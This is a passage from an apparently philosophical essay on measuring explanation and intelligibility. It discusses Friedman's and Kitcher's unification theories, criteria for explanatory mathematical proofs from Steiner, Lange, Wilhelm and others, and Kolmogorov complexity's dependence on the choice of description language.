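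To turn this into a measure, Friedman had to say what counts as one fact. Joining three gas laws with "and" makes them one sentence, but doesn't help anyone understand gases better. A logician can also split any law S into two statements, a consequence P and "if P, then S". Friedman therefore counted statements separately only if scientists have separate grounds for accepting them. The three gas laws each have their own evidence, so joining them doesn't lower the count. The only reason to believe "if P, then S" may be that S is true, so splitting S doesn't raise the count. Friedman called a law atomic if it can't be divided into separately acceptable parts. Roughly, a law explains its separately acceptable consequences if adding it to them reduces the number of atomic laws needed to state the whole set.

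In 1976 Kitcher showed that, on this definition, only atomic laws can explain. In *Explanation = unification?*, Roche and Sober make a similar argument. Suppose a law divides into two separately acceptable parts. Both parts are already among the law's consequences, and together they are equivalent to it, so adding the law doesn't change the count. Yet scientists often need to combine laws to explain something. For example, physicists explain why a gas cools when it expands without taking in heat by combining the gas law with the conservation of energy. Each has its own evidence, and the cooling follows from neither alone.

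Roche and Sober think a change to the definition can meet Kitcher's objection, but they have serious objections of their own to Friedman's use of separate acceptability. They interpret sufficient evidence for accepting a law as evidence that raises the law's probability above some threshold. The count can then depend on which experiments scientists happen to have done. Two laws count separately if a different experiment established each one, but they count as one if the only evidence is a single experiment that established both.

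### Kitcher's argument patterns

Kitcher proposed counting patterns of reasoning instead of facts. He introduced the theory in *Explanatory Unification* (1981) and developed it most fully in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989). He agreed with Friedman that science reduces the number of brute facts, but thought it does so by showing that the same pattern applies to situations that had seemed different.

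He defines an argument pattern as a schematic argument together with its filling instructions and its classification. A schematic argument is a sequence of schematic sentences, in which dummy letters replace some of the non-logical words. For example, people with two copies of the sickling allele (a version of a gene) develop sickle-cell anaemia, and the corresponding schematic sentence might be "organisms with two copies of A develop P". The filling instructions specify what may replace each letter, in this case the name of an allele for A and the name of a trait for P. The classification identifies which sentences are premises, which follow from which, and by what rules.

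One of Kitcher's examples is a pattern he calls Mendel, which geneticists can use to work out how a trait will be distributed among the offspring of a cross. Here is a slightly shortened version, with the letters filled in for two pea plants that each have one allele for tallness (T) and one for shortness (t).

| Schematic sentence | Filled in for pea height | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There are two alleles, A and a. A is dominant and a is recessive. | The alleles are T and t. T is dominant. | Premise |
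| 2. AA and Aa individuals have trait P; aa individuals have trait P′. | TT and Tt plants are tall; tt plants are short. | Premise |
| 3. The individuals have the allele combinations G₁, G₂, … | Both parents are Tt. | Premise |
| 4. An individual with alleles y and z passes y to any one of its offspring with probability ½. | Each parent passes on T with probability ½. | Premise |
| 5. The expected distribution of allele combinations is D. | ¼ TT, ½ Tt, ¼ tt | From 3 and 4, by the rules of probability |
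| 6. The expected distribution of traits is E. | ¾ tall, ¼ short | From 2 and 5 |

Whoever fills in line 3 must also show that it is consistent with the traits people have observed. If one parent is tt instead of Tt, the same six lines predict that half the offspring will be tall and half short. With different alleles and traits, the lines also apply to round and wrinkled seeds.

Kitcher calls one pattern more stringent than another if its conditions are harder to satisfy. Patterns range from one so loose that every argument fits it to one so strict that it fits only a single derivation, with Mendel's in between.

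K is the set of statements that the scientific community accepts at a given time. A systematization of K is a set of derivations of some of these statements from others. The explanatory store, E(K), is the systematization that best unifies K, reaching as many conclusions as possible with patterns that are as few and as stringent as possible. A derivation is an acceptable explanation for people who believe K if it belongs to E(K). Anyone who accepts a pattern must also accept every derivation from K that fits it, so a person who uses a pattern to explain the orbit of Mars can't reject the same reasoning about Venus.

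A standard example in the philosophy of explanation illustrates the comparison. A magician casts a spell on some salt, which then dissolves in water. We can deduce that this salt will dissolve from the true statement that all hexed salt dissolves in water, but the spell has nothing to do with why it dissolves. Suppose K describes ten samples of salt dissolving, four of which the magician has hexed. With the chemical pattern, we derive the dissolving from the molecular structure of salt and water.

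| Patterns in the store | Number of patterns | Samples explained |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 1 | 10 |
| Spells | 1 | 4 |
| Chemistry and spells | 2 | 10 |

Chemistry alone explains more than spells alone, and adding spells to chemistry requires an extra pattern but explains nothing new. This comparison doesn't depend on whether readers find the magician's derivation satisfying.

The derivation that unifies more is sometimes also much easier to follow. In another of Kitcher's examples, a city's hospitals record about 1.04 boys for every girl over a century. A complete causal history would include countless details about sperm, eggs and pregnancies. Kitcher prefers to explain the ratio by natural selection, which keeps the numbers of males and females roughly equal at the age of reproduction. Since more boys than girls die before that age, more boys must be born. This explanation applies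 to any large human population and can be stated in two sentences.

Kitcher also takes up the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's observation that students can know a theory's equations and still be unable to do the exercises at the end of the chapter. For Kitcher, knowing a theory involves internalizing its argument patterns, which these students haven't done. This view is similar to de Regt's emphasis on skills, but Kitcher specifies what students have to learn without describing the students.

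### Spurious unification

Trivial derivations can score well on Kitcher's measure. The pattern "α, therefore α", where α can be any accepted statement, yields every conclusion in K by deriving each statement from itself. Kitcher can reply that this pattern has little unifying power because it isn't stringent at all. But he noticed a way around this reply. We can replace the pattern Mendel with "α, therefore α" and restrict α to the conclusions that Mendel yields. The replacement yields the same conclusions and is at least as stringent. If we replace every pattern in the store this way, the new set scores as well as the original, although it explains each fact only by citing that same fact.

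Kitcher's solution in 1981 was to exclude any pattern that could yield any sentence at all if someone changed its filling instructions. This excludes "α, therefore α", since only the instructions limit what α can be. In *Explanation and determination*, Gijsbers (2011) argues that the rule excludes some good explanations and lets in some bad ones. For example, we might explain why a rose is red by saying that John planted it and that he plants only red roses. This seems a good explanation, but the rule excludes it because its form, "α; if α, then β; therefore β", could yield any sentence. The rule permits "α is bigger than the moon, therefore α is bigger than the moon", because this pattern can yield only conclusions about things being bigger than the moon.

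A different restriction in the 1989 theory might help. It allows patterns and their filling instructions to use only projectable predicates, meaning descriptions that we can reliably extend from observed cases to unobserved ones. "Green" is presumably projectable, but "is a conclusion that Mendel reaches" doesn't look like a natural way to classify anything. Gijsbers thinks the 1989 theory is just as vulnerable as the earlier one. Even if the restriction works, the result depends heavily on which predicates are projectable.

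Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert, who developed a rival theory of unification, avoid the problem by counting premises. In their theory, as Gijsbers describes it, deriving an observation from something more basic increases unification, while adding a new basic hypothesis decreases it. Deriving a fact from itself leaves it as basic as before, so unification does not increase. But their theory does refer to a reader, because it measures the unity of a particular person's or community's knowledge, including the arguments they have mastered.

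### Shadows and planets

We can calculate the length of a tower's shadow from the tower's height and the elevation of the sun. We can also calculate the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the tower is that high. Kitcher wanted to account for this difference without assuming anything about causes. Scientists already explain the sizes of towers, stars and organisms by how these things originated and what has happened to them since. Adding a second pattern of argument, which derives sizes from shadows, would yield no new conclusions. Replacing the first pattern with the second would lose conclusions about objects in the dark, which have no shadows.

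Someone might object that everything may have some disposition to cast a shadow, from which we could derive its size. A tower in the dark would cast one if there were a light, a sheet of glass would if someone painted it, and an embryo's gut would if someone unrolled it and shone a lamp on it. Kitcher replies that these dispositions have too little in common to count as one property, so the objector is using many patterns.

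In 1992 Eric Barnes, another philosopher of science, found an example that this reply doesn't cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to the solar system. Newton's laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time. From the planets' present positions, velocities and masses, an astronomer can derive where they will be in a hundred years. From their state in a hundred years, the astronomer could derive where they are now, using the same laws and kinds of premises. The two sets of derivations seem equally unified, and neither needs artificial predicates. Yet we normally think that earlier states explain later ones and not the reverse. Gijsbers makes a similar objection by replacing Kitcher's pattern about how things originated with one that reasons backwards from how they end up.

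One could accept the result and say that in fundamental physics neither direction is more explanatory than the other. As the Encyclopedia points out, Kitcher can't say this, because he claims that our ordinary judgments about causes come from unification. In his view, each of us absorbs these judgments from a community whose earlier members formed them while trying to unify what they knew. This might explain how we inherit a preference for one direction, but not where the preference came from if the two directions are equally unified.

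The objection is weaker against unification as a measure of intelligibility. Calculating a past eclipse is no harder than calculating a future one, and a reader who can follow one calculation can follow the other. People may generally find it easier to reason from causes to effects, but Kitcher's measure doesn't take facts about people into account.

### Unifying without explaining, and explaining without unifying

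Gijsbers argues that unification is neither sufficient nor necessary for explanation. To show that it is not sufficient, he imagines that all we know about a town is a list of its residents, their clubs and whether they were bald. According to the list, every member of the Rotary Club was bald. The pattern "X belonged to the Rotary; all its members were bald; therefore X was bald" gives a new conclusion for each member. If the club was big enough, these conclusions outweigh the disadvantage of adding a pattern, and Kitcher has to accept the derivation as an explanation, even though belonging to the Rotary didn't make anybody bald.

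The Encyclopedia has an example from statistics. Researchers may find that one common factor summarizes the results of ten intelligence tests. They can derive all 45 correlations between pairs of tests from ten numbers, each measuring how strongly one test is related to the factor. This is an economical summary, but it may do nothing to explain why some people do better than others.

Gijsbers's example of an explanation that doesn't unify is Max Planck's idea that light comes in discrete quantities. It explained the spectrum of radiation from hot bodies but conflicted with the wave theory of light, so it undid many connections physicists had made using that theory. At first hardly anyone believed it, not even Planck. Gijsbers thinks we prefer unifying explanations because their premises are easier to believe, not because they explain more. In Roche and Sober's more everyday example, a rose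 and a fire hydrant are both red, and the correct explanation is that their colors have separate causes.

In a separate objection, also published in 1992, Barnes denied Friedman's assumption that deriving one brute fact from another adds nothing to our understanding. Suppose a doctor traces a patient's rash to a virus that nobody has seen before. The virus is as unexplained as the rash was, and no other illness has become easier to explain. Still, the doctor seems to understand the rash better.

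Some of these cases matter less here than they do for Kitcher, because intelligibility is not the same as explanation. The Rotary derivation explains nothing, but anyone can follow it. Barnes's point about understanding is more serious. Friedman described scientific understanding as global, and Kitcher thought we can judge an explanation only as part of a whole system. But someone can ask whether a single proof is intelligible, and the answer may have little to do with how well the rest of mathematics fits together.

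### Where a reader may have entered

Kitcher's measure doesn't mention readers, but several of its inputs may contain information about them. The most obvious is K, the beliefs of a particular community. If the beliefs change, so do the acceptable explanations. Kitcher intends this, and he defines correct explanations separately. They are the ones that would belong to the explanatory store in the limit if science continued indefinitely, with scientists revising their beliefs, language and argument patterns according to rational principles.

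This definition doesn't depend on any actual community, but it commits Kitcher to denying that there are causes beyond those that such an inquiry would find. The philosopher David Lewis had asked what would happen if the world isn't unified. Kitcher answered that scientists might then end up with a great many patterns, but there would be no further causes that they had missed. Even if this works as an account of explanation, it doesn't help with intelligibility, because what scientists would accept in the limit doesn't tell us what anyone can follow today. Even the K of a present-day community is not much like a real person's beliefs, because Kitcher assumes that it includes every logical consequence of the statements in it. That would make every theorem obvious to anyone who believed the axioms.

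The vocabulary is harder to specify without reference to readers. Kitcher prohibits predicates like "is hexed, or is unhexed and has the molecular structure NaCl" because they can disguise two patterns as one. But he judges which predicates are artificial by the language that scientists share. He accepts that scientists sometimes have good reasons to change that language, as when James Clerk Maxwell's theory brought light and electromagnetic radiation together as transverse waves travelling at the same speed. So he requires anyone who proposes a new predicate to answer the existing arguments against it. One such argument is that observing black ravens doesn't support the claim that everything that is a raven or a banana is black or yellow, because it provides no evidence about bananas.

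This rules out the crude tricks, but it relies on people's existing judgments about what counts as evidence for what. Kitcher can again appeal to the limit of inquiry and say that the projectable predicates are those scientists would end up with. But it is a further assumption that minds that group things very differently would end up with the same predicates. Measures based on description length face a similar question about the choice of code.

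Kitcher also doesn't say how to weigh the number of patterns against their stringency and the number of conclusions. Mendel studied seven traits in peas. Two alleles can combine in three ways (TT, Tt and tt), which makes six kinds of cross for each trait and forty-two for all seven. The single pattern in the table above covers all forty-two. Seven separate patterns, one for each trait, would also cover them, and each would be more stringent because it allows only one pair of alleles.

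Kitcher's rules don't rank these two sets, since one has fewer patterns and the other has stricter ones. He hoped that in such cases a third set would combine the advantages of both, though he admitted he didn't know whether this was true. No third set can do so here, because it would have to consist of a single pattern at least as strict as one of the seven, and a pattern that strict covers only the six crosses for one trait.

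Kitcher expects that we can compare real scientific theories without exact weights, and he may be right, since no geneticist would want seven patterns when one is enough. But a gardener who only wants tall peas might find the pattern for height easier to use than the general one. To settle such cases with a measure of intelligibility, someone has to set the weights, which may mean deciding who the explanation is for.

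The most serious difficulty for unification as a measure of intelligibility is that people may be unable to follow the store that scores best, as Kitcher's own examples illustrate. Geneticists extended the Mendel pattern step by step to cover more cases, and the version that includes molecular biology requires the DNA sequence of every relevant allele, the way cells make proteins from it, and details of cell biology and embryology. Kitcher says biologists always know too little about cells and embryos to complete such a derivation. In chemistry, deriving chemical bonds from quantum mechanics is mathematically manageable only in the simplest cases. The measure does not penalize length, and spelling out the intermediate steps can even improve a pattern's score by making it more stringent.

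The Encyclopedia raises the related problem that if only the most unified theory available explains anything, then Galileo's law of falling bodies stopped explaining how things fall once physicists had Newton's theory, and Newton's theory stopped explaining it once they had general relativity. This is an odd view of explanation, and it is wrong as an account of intelligibility because far more people can reason with Galileo's law than with general relativity.

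Kitcher could reply that he was defining explanation and never claimed that people could follow the results. But in a note to the 1989 paper he conceded that formal derivations might be a clumsy way to express his idea, and that another approach might better capture what it is to use the "same way of thinking again and again". Colleagues had suggested that he look to artificial intelligence or to connectionism, which models thinking with networks of simple units. If we counted ways of thinking instead of forms of argument, we would have to say whose thinking we meant, because two people can follow the same derivation in different ways.

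## Whether a mathematical proof can be explanatory in itself

Kitcher wanted his theory to cover mathematics as well as the natural sciences, and mathematics is probably the best place to look for explanations that don't depend on an audience. Theorems have no causes, so nobody has to say why earlier states explain later ones. Once mathematicians have settled on axioms and rules, the axioms and rules determine what follows from them. If some proofs explain their theorems while others only establish them, the difference might be an ordinary mathematical fact.

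### Counting factors of two

The philosopher Mark Steiner tried to identify this difference in 1978. He thought that we explain a thing's behaviour by deducing it from the thing's nature, or essence. The usual definition of essence, as the properties a thing could not lack, is useless in mathematics, where every truth is necessary. Steiner therefore relied on what he called a characterizing property, which distinguishes an object from the other members of some family. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues quote his definition in *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*. An explanatory proof refers to a characterizing property of something in the theorem, and it must be "evident" from the proof that the result depends on this property. If we substitute another member of the family, we should be able to see that the theorem fails or changes.

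One of his examples is a proof that √2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction a/b equals it. If a/b did equal √2, then a² would equal 2b². Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, and squaring it doubles how often each prime occurs. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 contains two 2s, and 12² = 144 contains four. So a² and b² each contain an even number of 2s, while 2b² contains one more than b² and therefore an odd number, so a² can't equal 2b².

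If we replace 2 with 4, the equation becomes a² = 4b². The 4 contributes two 2s, so both sides contain an even number of 2s and the contradiction disappears. It should disappear, because √4 is 2, which is rational. If we replace 2 with 3 instead, the proof works again as long as we count 3s.

The better-known proof assumes that a/b is in lowest terms. Since a² = 2b² is even, a is even, so we can write it as 2c. Then b² = 2c², so b is even too, and a/b was not in lowest terms. Steiner thought that this proof doesn't explain the theorem. The two proofs differ objectively in how they extend to other numbers. The familiar proof needs the fact that if 2 divides a², then 2 divides a. The corresponding claim about 4 is false, since 4 divides 36 but not 6, and this fits the fact that √4 is rational. But the claim is also false for 12, which divides 36 but not 6, even though √12 is irrational. Counting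 factors gives the right answer for both. Because 12 has only one factor of 3, 12b² has an odd number of them and can't equal a².

Steiner had considered other criteria. According to the online summary *explanations of mathematical explanation*, he dismissed the idea that a proof explains if people can visualize it, because he found it too subjective. He also rejected the logician Solomon Feferman's suggestion that explanatory proofs are the more general ones, and offered a proof of Pythagoras's theorem that he considered more general but less explanatory.

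Philosophers generally consider his own criterion unpromising too, according to D'Alessandro. Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu found a proof about the convergence of series that its author called explanatory, though it has no obvious characterizing property. Lange pointed to an apparently explanatory proof about isosceles trapezoids that fails for other trapezoids without yielding a related theorem.

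### Equations before and after Galois

Kitcher's main mathematical example concerns formulas for solving equations. Schoolchildren learn one for quadratic equations, and by the end of the eighteenth century mathematicians had long known how to solve equations whose highest power is x³ or x⁴. To solve x³ + 6x = 20, for instance, we can substitute y − 2/y for x. The equation becomes y⁶ − 20y³ − 8 = 0, a quadratic in y³. The quadratic formula gives y³ = 10 + √108, so y is about 2.732 and x is 2.

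A similar trick works for x⁴. Yet mathematicians such as Joseph-Louis Lagrange felt that these tricks did not show why equations up to the fourth degree have such formulas. Lagrange studied how swapping an equation's solutions affects various expressions. Évariste Galois later developed this into a general theory. He associated each equation with a group, made up of the rearrangements of its solutions that preserve the algebraic relations between them. A formula using only arithmetic and roots exists exactly when this group breaks down into simple enough pieces. It always does for equations up to the fourth degree, but not for most equations of the fifth degree. D'Alessandro notes that philosophers widely regard Galois's work as explaining why those equations have no general formula.

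Kitcher sees the same improvement in the history of another theorem. If a smooth curve starts below the horizontal axis and ends above it, it must cross the axis somewhere. A drawing convinces almost anyone of this, but Bernard Bolzano complained that it doesn't give the reason, because the theorem is about numbers and functions and the drawing is about geometry. The proof he sought, which Karl Weierstrass completed, relies on properties of the real numbers. Mathematicians could then extend the result from smooth curves to all continuous ones. Kitcher thinks explanatory proofs typically resemble proofs of more general results in this way, while proofs that don't explain work only for the case at hand.

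This kind of generality can be defined without referring to a reader, but it can make a proof harder to follow. Anyone who knows some school algebra can check the substitution for x³ + 6x = 20 in a few minutes, whereas learning Galois theory normally takes a university course. Rankings based on counting argument patterns also don't always match mathematicians' judgments. Hafner and Mancosu compared three proofs of one theorem from the same textbook, and counting patterns produced a different ranking from the textbook authors'.

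### Features that stand out

Lange proposed a more general account of explanatory proofs in 2014. He divides a theorem into a set-up and a result. If a feature of the result is salient, or stands out, a proof explains the theorem by using a feature of the same kind in the set-up. For example, if the result has a striking symmetry, an explanatory proof derives it from a symmetry in the set-up.

Another of his examples uses the number pad of a calculator, which has 7, 8 and 9 in the top row, 4, 5 and 6 in the middle, and 1, 2 and 3 at the bottom. Choose a row, column or main diagonal and type its three digits forwards and then backwards. This gives sixteen possible numbers, including 123321, 852258 and 357753, and 37 divides all of them. One way to prove this is to do sixteen divisions. But the three digits always go up or down in equal steps, so we can write them as a, a + d and a + 2d. The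 whole number is then

111,111a + 12,210d = 1,221 × (91a + 10d),

and 1,221 is 33 × 37. Here the salient feature is that the result holds for every one of these numbers. The sixteen divisions make this look like a coincidence, while the algebra derives it from something that the numbers have in common.

Lange accepts that context matters, since he holds that the distinction between proofs that explain and proofs that merely establish exists only when some feature of the theorem is salient. Cheng and McLarty (2026), in *On the Depth of Wiles's Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, see a danger of circularity. If the only sign that a feature is salient is that deep, explanatory proofs use it, then we can't use salience to identify those proofs.

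### Depth and simplicity

Wilhelm doubts that Lange's account can measure how much a proof explains. He finds Lange's term "exploits" too unclear to base a measure on. He grants that one feature can be more salient than another, but Lange attributes salience to features of theorems, so salience can't be used to rank two proofs of the same theorem. On Wilhelm's own account, which compares proofs of the same theorem from the same premises, one proof is at least as explanatory as another if it balances structural depth and simplicity at least as well.

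Simplicity depends on the number of lines in a fully formal version of the proof, their length, and the number of non-logical symbols. Depth depends on how much the facts in the proof reveal about the structures that the premises and theorem describe. The fact that the digits go up in equal steps applies to all the calculator numbers, while the fact that 37 divides 123321 concerns only one. The algebraic proof is both simpler and deeper than the sixteen divisions, so it explains more.

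Wilhelm also thinks that direct proofs generally explain more than proofs by contradiction. He writes the factor-counting proof both ways. The direct version shows in seven lines that the ratio of any two whole numbers isn't √2. The version that assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction takes eight lines.

Wilhelm's account works well when one proof is both deeper and shorter than another. When a proof is deeper but longer, someone has to decide how many extra lines the depth is worth, and Wilhelm doesn't say how. He also explains depth through examples rather than defining it, and he allows that a different choice of axioms could reverse the ranking. Objectivist accounts can also differ widely on the same proof. For example, we can prove Pythagoras's theorem by putting 90° into the law of cosines, c² = a² + b² − 2ab cos C, where C is the angle opposite side c. This proof satisfies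 Steiner's criterion, because changing the angle shows exactly how the theorem changes. Yet Wilhelm uses it as an example of a proof that explains less than Euclid's.

### Accounts that name an agent

According to Delarivière, Frans and Van Kerkhove (2017), in *Mathematical Explanation*, a proof explains a theorem to someone if it gives them abilities that are part of understanding why the theorem is true. Whether it does so depends on the person's background knowledge and skills, and on their interests, which determine which abilities count.

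In Steiner's example, this means the agent has to find the characterizing property and work out what happens when it changes. If a student reads the factor-counting proof and can then prove that √3 is irrational and say why the argument fails for √4, the proof has explained the theorem to that student. It does not explain the theorem to a student who has never heard of prime factors, though it might after some lessons.

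Two experts may also want different things from a proof. Weierstrass used a formula to define a continuous curve that has no tangent at any point. In 1904 Helge von Koch accepted the proof but complained that the formula hid the curve's geometrical nature, so one could not see why it had no tangents. He constructed his own curve, now known as the Koch snowflake, by a purely geometrical process. Von Koch could follow Weierstrass's argument, so a difference in skill doesn't account for his complaint.

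Delarivière and colleagues do not need a theory of the mind. They attribute understanding to any agent with the right abilities, and they count research communities and sophisticated theorem-proving programs as agents.

*Functional explanation in mathematics* (Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, 2019) uses a theory of the mind. It adopts the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's idea that explanations are, roughly, things that produce understanding, and draws on psychology to describe how they do so. Conscious thought takes place in working memory, which holds about seven items at most and loses them within about thirty seconds unless the person rehearses them. Long-term memory has no practical limit and stores schemas, which are organized bodies of knowledge that a person can treat as a single item. For example, the telephone number 01123 581321 is hard to remember unless you notice that its digits are the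 start of the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. On this account, a person understands something when they have stored a sufficiently well-organized schema of it.

Inglis and Mejía-Ramos think Steiner's characterizing properties help because readers can more easily retrieve what they already know, and connect it to what is new, when a proof and its theorem involve the same property. Mejía-Ramos and colleagues apply this to √2, where prime factorization helps readers build a better-connected schema of irrational numbers, but only if they already have a schema for prime factorization to retrieve. Similarly, Lange's salient features direct readers' attention, and Kitcher's unification merges several schemas into one. On this view, all three philosophers found features that make understanding more likely and mistook those features for the definition of understanding.

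The account explains why these criteria often work and why each has counterexamples. But it does so after the fact, and psychologists could probably explain almost any feature that mathematicians liked in a similar way. The account would be more convincing if it could predict which of two unfamiliar proofs readers will understand better.

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern needs much less psychology for his formal account, which describes agents by what they consider possible. Someone looking at a 200-digit prime number may not know whether it is prime, so Halpern allows them to consider possible a world in which it isn't, even though such a world contradicts arithmetic. This avoids Kitcher's assumption that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs.

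### Evident to whom

Steiner says that the dependence on a characterizing property must be "evident" and that "we should be able to see" how the theorem changes. Lange's account requires features that stand out. Even Wilhelm measures a fact's depth by how much it "illuminates" a structure. All these words seem to require an observer. Delarivière and colleagues notice the tension in Steiner, who mentions no agent but requires things that only an agent can do.

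Inglis and Mejía-Ramos repeat an anecdote in which Feferman gave Steiner a proof that Feferman found explanatory and challenged him to find its characterizing property. Steiner found one and used it to derive another theorem. But if Feferman, an eminent logician, had not seen the property, it can't have been why he found the proof explanatory.

Objectivists can answer that these words are unnecessary. We could delete "evident" from Steiner's definition and require only that the argument fail for exactly those members of the family for which the theorem fails. A computer could test this for √2 by replacing 2 with 3, 4, 12 and so on. Lange could likewise say that context decides which feature of a theorem we are asking about, but the answer depends only on the proof. Two people who ask about different features of the calculator numbers want different explanations, but the sixteen divisions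 don't show either of them what the numbers have in common. Steiner recognized that an object can belong to several families, so what characterizes it depends on which family we choose. Objectivists can reply that choosing a family doesn't require describing a mind.

Wilhelm gives each proof a degree of explanatoriness between 0 and 1, and says that a proof explains its theorem if this degree exceeds a threshold. The degree does not depend on anyone's mind, but the threshold varies with the context, and he suggests estimating it by experiments with people. An explanatory proof provides only the "scaffolding" for understanding. To gain understanding from it, a reader must also know enough mathematics and be comfortable with the notation.

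This is a good defence of objective explanation, but it doesn't help define intelligibility objectively, because "evident" was the part of Steiner's definition that dealt with intelligibility. Without that word, a proof could pass his test even if only a computer could detect the dependence on the characterizing property. If a reader needs a suitable background as well as the scaffolding, the scaffolding alone doesn't determine whether the reader will understand.

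### Depth in the eyes of a community

Mathematicians also praise proofs for being deep, and philosophers disagree about whether depth depends on an audience. Alasdair Urquhart concluded that depth is relative to the audience and the historical period. Lange thinks it depends on context but is still objective. Cheng and McLarty take a similar middle position in their study of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

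According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. Gerhard Frey proposed using a supposed counterexample to construct an elliptic curve, a kind of curve defined by a cubic equation. Ken Ribet proved that Frey's curve would not be modular, meaning that no function of a certain highly symmetrical kind would match its arithmetic. Wiles then proved that every curve in a class that includes Frey's is modular. So the curve can't exist, and neither can the counterexample.

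Cheng and McLarty judge the proof by its difficulty, originality, fruitfulness, unity and explanatory power. They argue that each depends on context but can still be assessed with evidence. Its techniques are difficult or routine relative to the active researchers in the relevant fields. Originality depends on what those researchers already knew, but historians can check whether anyone had used an idea before. The standards also change over time. Cheng and McLarty say that the proof that √2 is irrational was once deep and is now straightforward.

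They also doubt that formal measures capture difficulty. Georg Cantor's proof that some infinite sets are larger than others is short but was conceptually hard. The proof that four colours are enough for any map is very long because it goes through a huge number of cases, but they consider it conceptually shallow. These examples count against Wilhelm's assumption that the simplicity people perceive in a proof generally matches the length and symbol count of its formal version.

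The middle position is plausible, and it doesn't need a theory of how mathematicians think. But it still depends on readers, because it specifies a community and then looks for evidence about what is difficult or new for that community. Cheng and McLarty say that they calibrated their criteria to Wiles's proof, so the criteria aren't tested by the proof meeting all five. They also credit the proof with a characterizing property in Steiner's sense. If so, what Steiner calls "evident" may be evident to very few people. Fermat's equation has solutions when n is 2, such as 3² + 4² = 5², but only a specialist could point to where the argument breaks down in that case.

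### Steps that come from nowhere

A reader can follow every step of a proof and still wonder how anyone thought of it. In 1949 the mathematician George Pólya discussed a rigorous proof that begins by defining a sequence whose first n terms multiply to (n + 1)ⁿ. He imagined readers protesting that the definition "pops up from nowhere".

Morris (2020), in *Motivated proofs*, calls a proof motivated if a typical reader can identify what each step is for and where it could reasonably have come from. The definition is relative to a context, which lists the definitions, theorems, techniques and rules of thumb available to the reader. The context also specifies how far the reader can apply each of them, since someone may recognize a quadratic in its usual form but not in an unfamiliar one.

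One of her examples is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the inner product of two vectors in terms of their lengths. Call the inner product B and the squared lengths A and C. If neither vector is a multiple of the other, then

A − 2αB + α²C > 0

for every number α. A typical proof now says "let α = B/C". Substituting this gives A − B²/C > 0, and therefore B² < AC, which is the theorem. Nothing is wrong with the step, but the proof gives no hint of why anyone would choose B/C. The left side is a quadratic in α, and B/C is where it takes its smallest value, so this choice gets the most information out of the inequality.

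Morris considers a reader who knows about quadratics but not the rule of thumb to apply an inequality where its two sides are as close as possible. This reader is unlikely to recognize the quadratic, because the variable is a Greek letter, the terms are in reverse order, and the textbook version has inner products as coefficients instead of the letters A, B and C used here. Morris's remedy is to add a couple of sentences to the proof, pointing out the quadratic and explaining why its minimum is useful.

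The revised proof has the same logical content as the original. A proof-checking program would skip the new sentences as comments, so a measure of intelligibility based only on the formal proof would rate both versions the same. Steiner rejected the idea that a proof explains if someone could have used it to discover the theorem, and he may have been right about explanation. But readers who know where a step came from can more easily reuse the idea, and reasoning with a result is part of intelligibility.

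Morris's typical reader has limited mental resources, which long chains of reasoning or cluttered notation can exhaust. Applying her definition requires more than a few numbers about the reader, though the definition includes no account of how memory works. To decide whether a proof needs extra sentences, an author has to know which rules of thumb readers have met and whether they would recognize a quadratic written backwards.

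## Compression and the choice of description language

Kitcher counted argument patterns, and Wilhelm counted lines and symbols. Both wanted a measure of economy that didn't depend on the reader, and computer scientists have a general theory that provides one for descriptions of any kind. But every description is written in some language, and the people who choose the language may choose one that suits them.

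The length of a number's description depends partly on the language used. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, points out that "ten to the ten" describes 10,000,000,000 in four syllables, while describing 637,291,037 by its digits takes eighteen. This is partly because the first number is a power of ten and partly because English speakers count in tens. In a language whose speakers counted in eights, 16,777,216 would have the equally short description, because it is 8⁸.

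### The shortest program

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently replaced ordinary language with programs for a universal computer, one that can imitate any other. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string s, relative to a universal computer U, is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print s:

K_U(s) = min{|p| : U(p) = s}

A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a short program can print "01" half a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because the program has to contain the tosses.

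The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of computer matters. For any two universal computers U and V, there is a constant c such that for every string s,

|K_U(s) − K_V(s)| ≤ c

The proof uses the fact that U is universal, so some program makes it imitate V. Putting that program in front of V's shortest program for s gives a program that makes U print s, so K_U(s) is at most K_V(s) plus the length of the imitation program. The same argument works with U and V swapped. The constant depends on the two computers but not on s, which is why Bédard can describe the measure as universal.

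### Two languages that disagree

The constant may be larger than the complexities we want to compare. Suppose x is a string of a thousand alternating digits whose shortest program on computer A is 40 bits long, and y is a record of 100 coin tosses whose shortest program on A is 100 bits long. Another computer, B, prints y when its program is the single digit 0. If a program starts with 1, B ignores the 1 and runs the rest as A would.

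| String | Complexity on A | Complexity on B |
|---|---|---|
| x (alternating digits) | 40 | 41 |
| y (coin tosses) | 100 | 1 |

The alternating digits are simpler than the coin tosses on A but more complex on B. B is still universal, and no string's complexity differs by more than 99 bits between the two computers, so the theorem holds. A difference of 99 bits hardly matters for strings with complexities in the millions of bits, but here it changes which string is simpler.

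The example is a smaller version of one in Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, where a contrived computer has a one-bit program that outputs the results of a million coin tosses. Similarly, any proof, however long and messy, has a one-bit description in some universal language.

Researchers have tried to exclude such languages by defining what makes a language natural, as in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008). *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes the choice of computer as one of the field's outstanding problems and shows that it amounts to choosing a code. Müller proposed giving more weight to computers that others can easily imitate. B can imitate A by adding one digit to each program, but A needs the whole of y to imitate B, so B should get a low weight. He imagined a random walk in which each computer leads to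 others that it imitates, and asked what share of its time the walk would spend at each computer in the long run. These shares never stabilize, because the walk can keep moving along an endless chain of computers that each mostly imitate the next.

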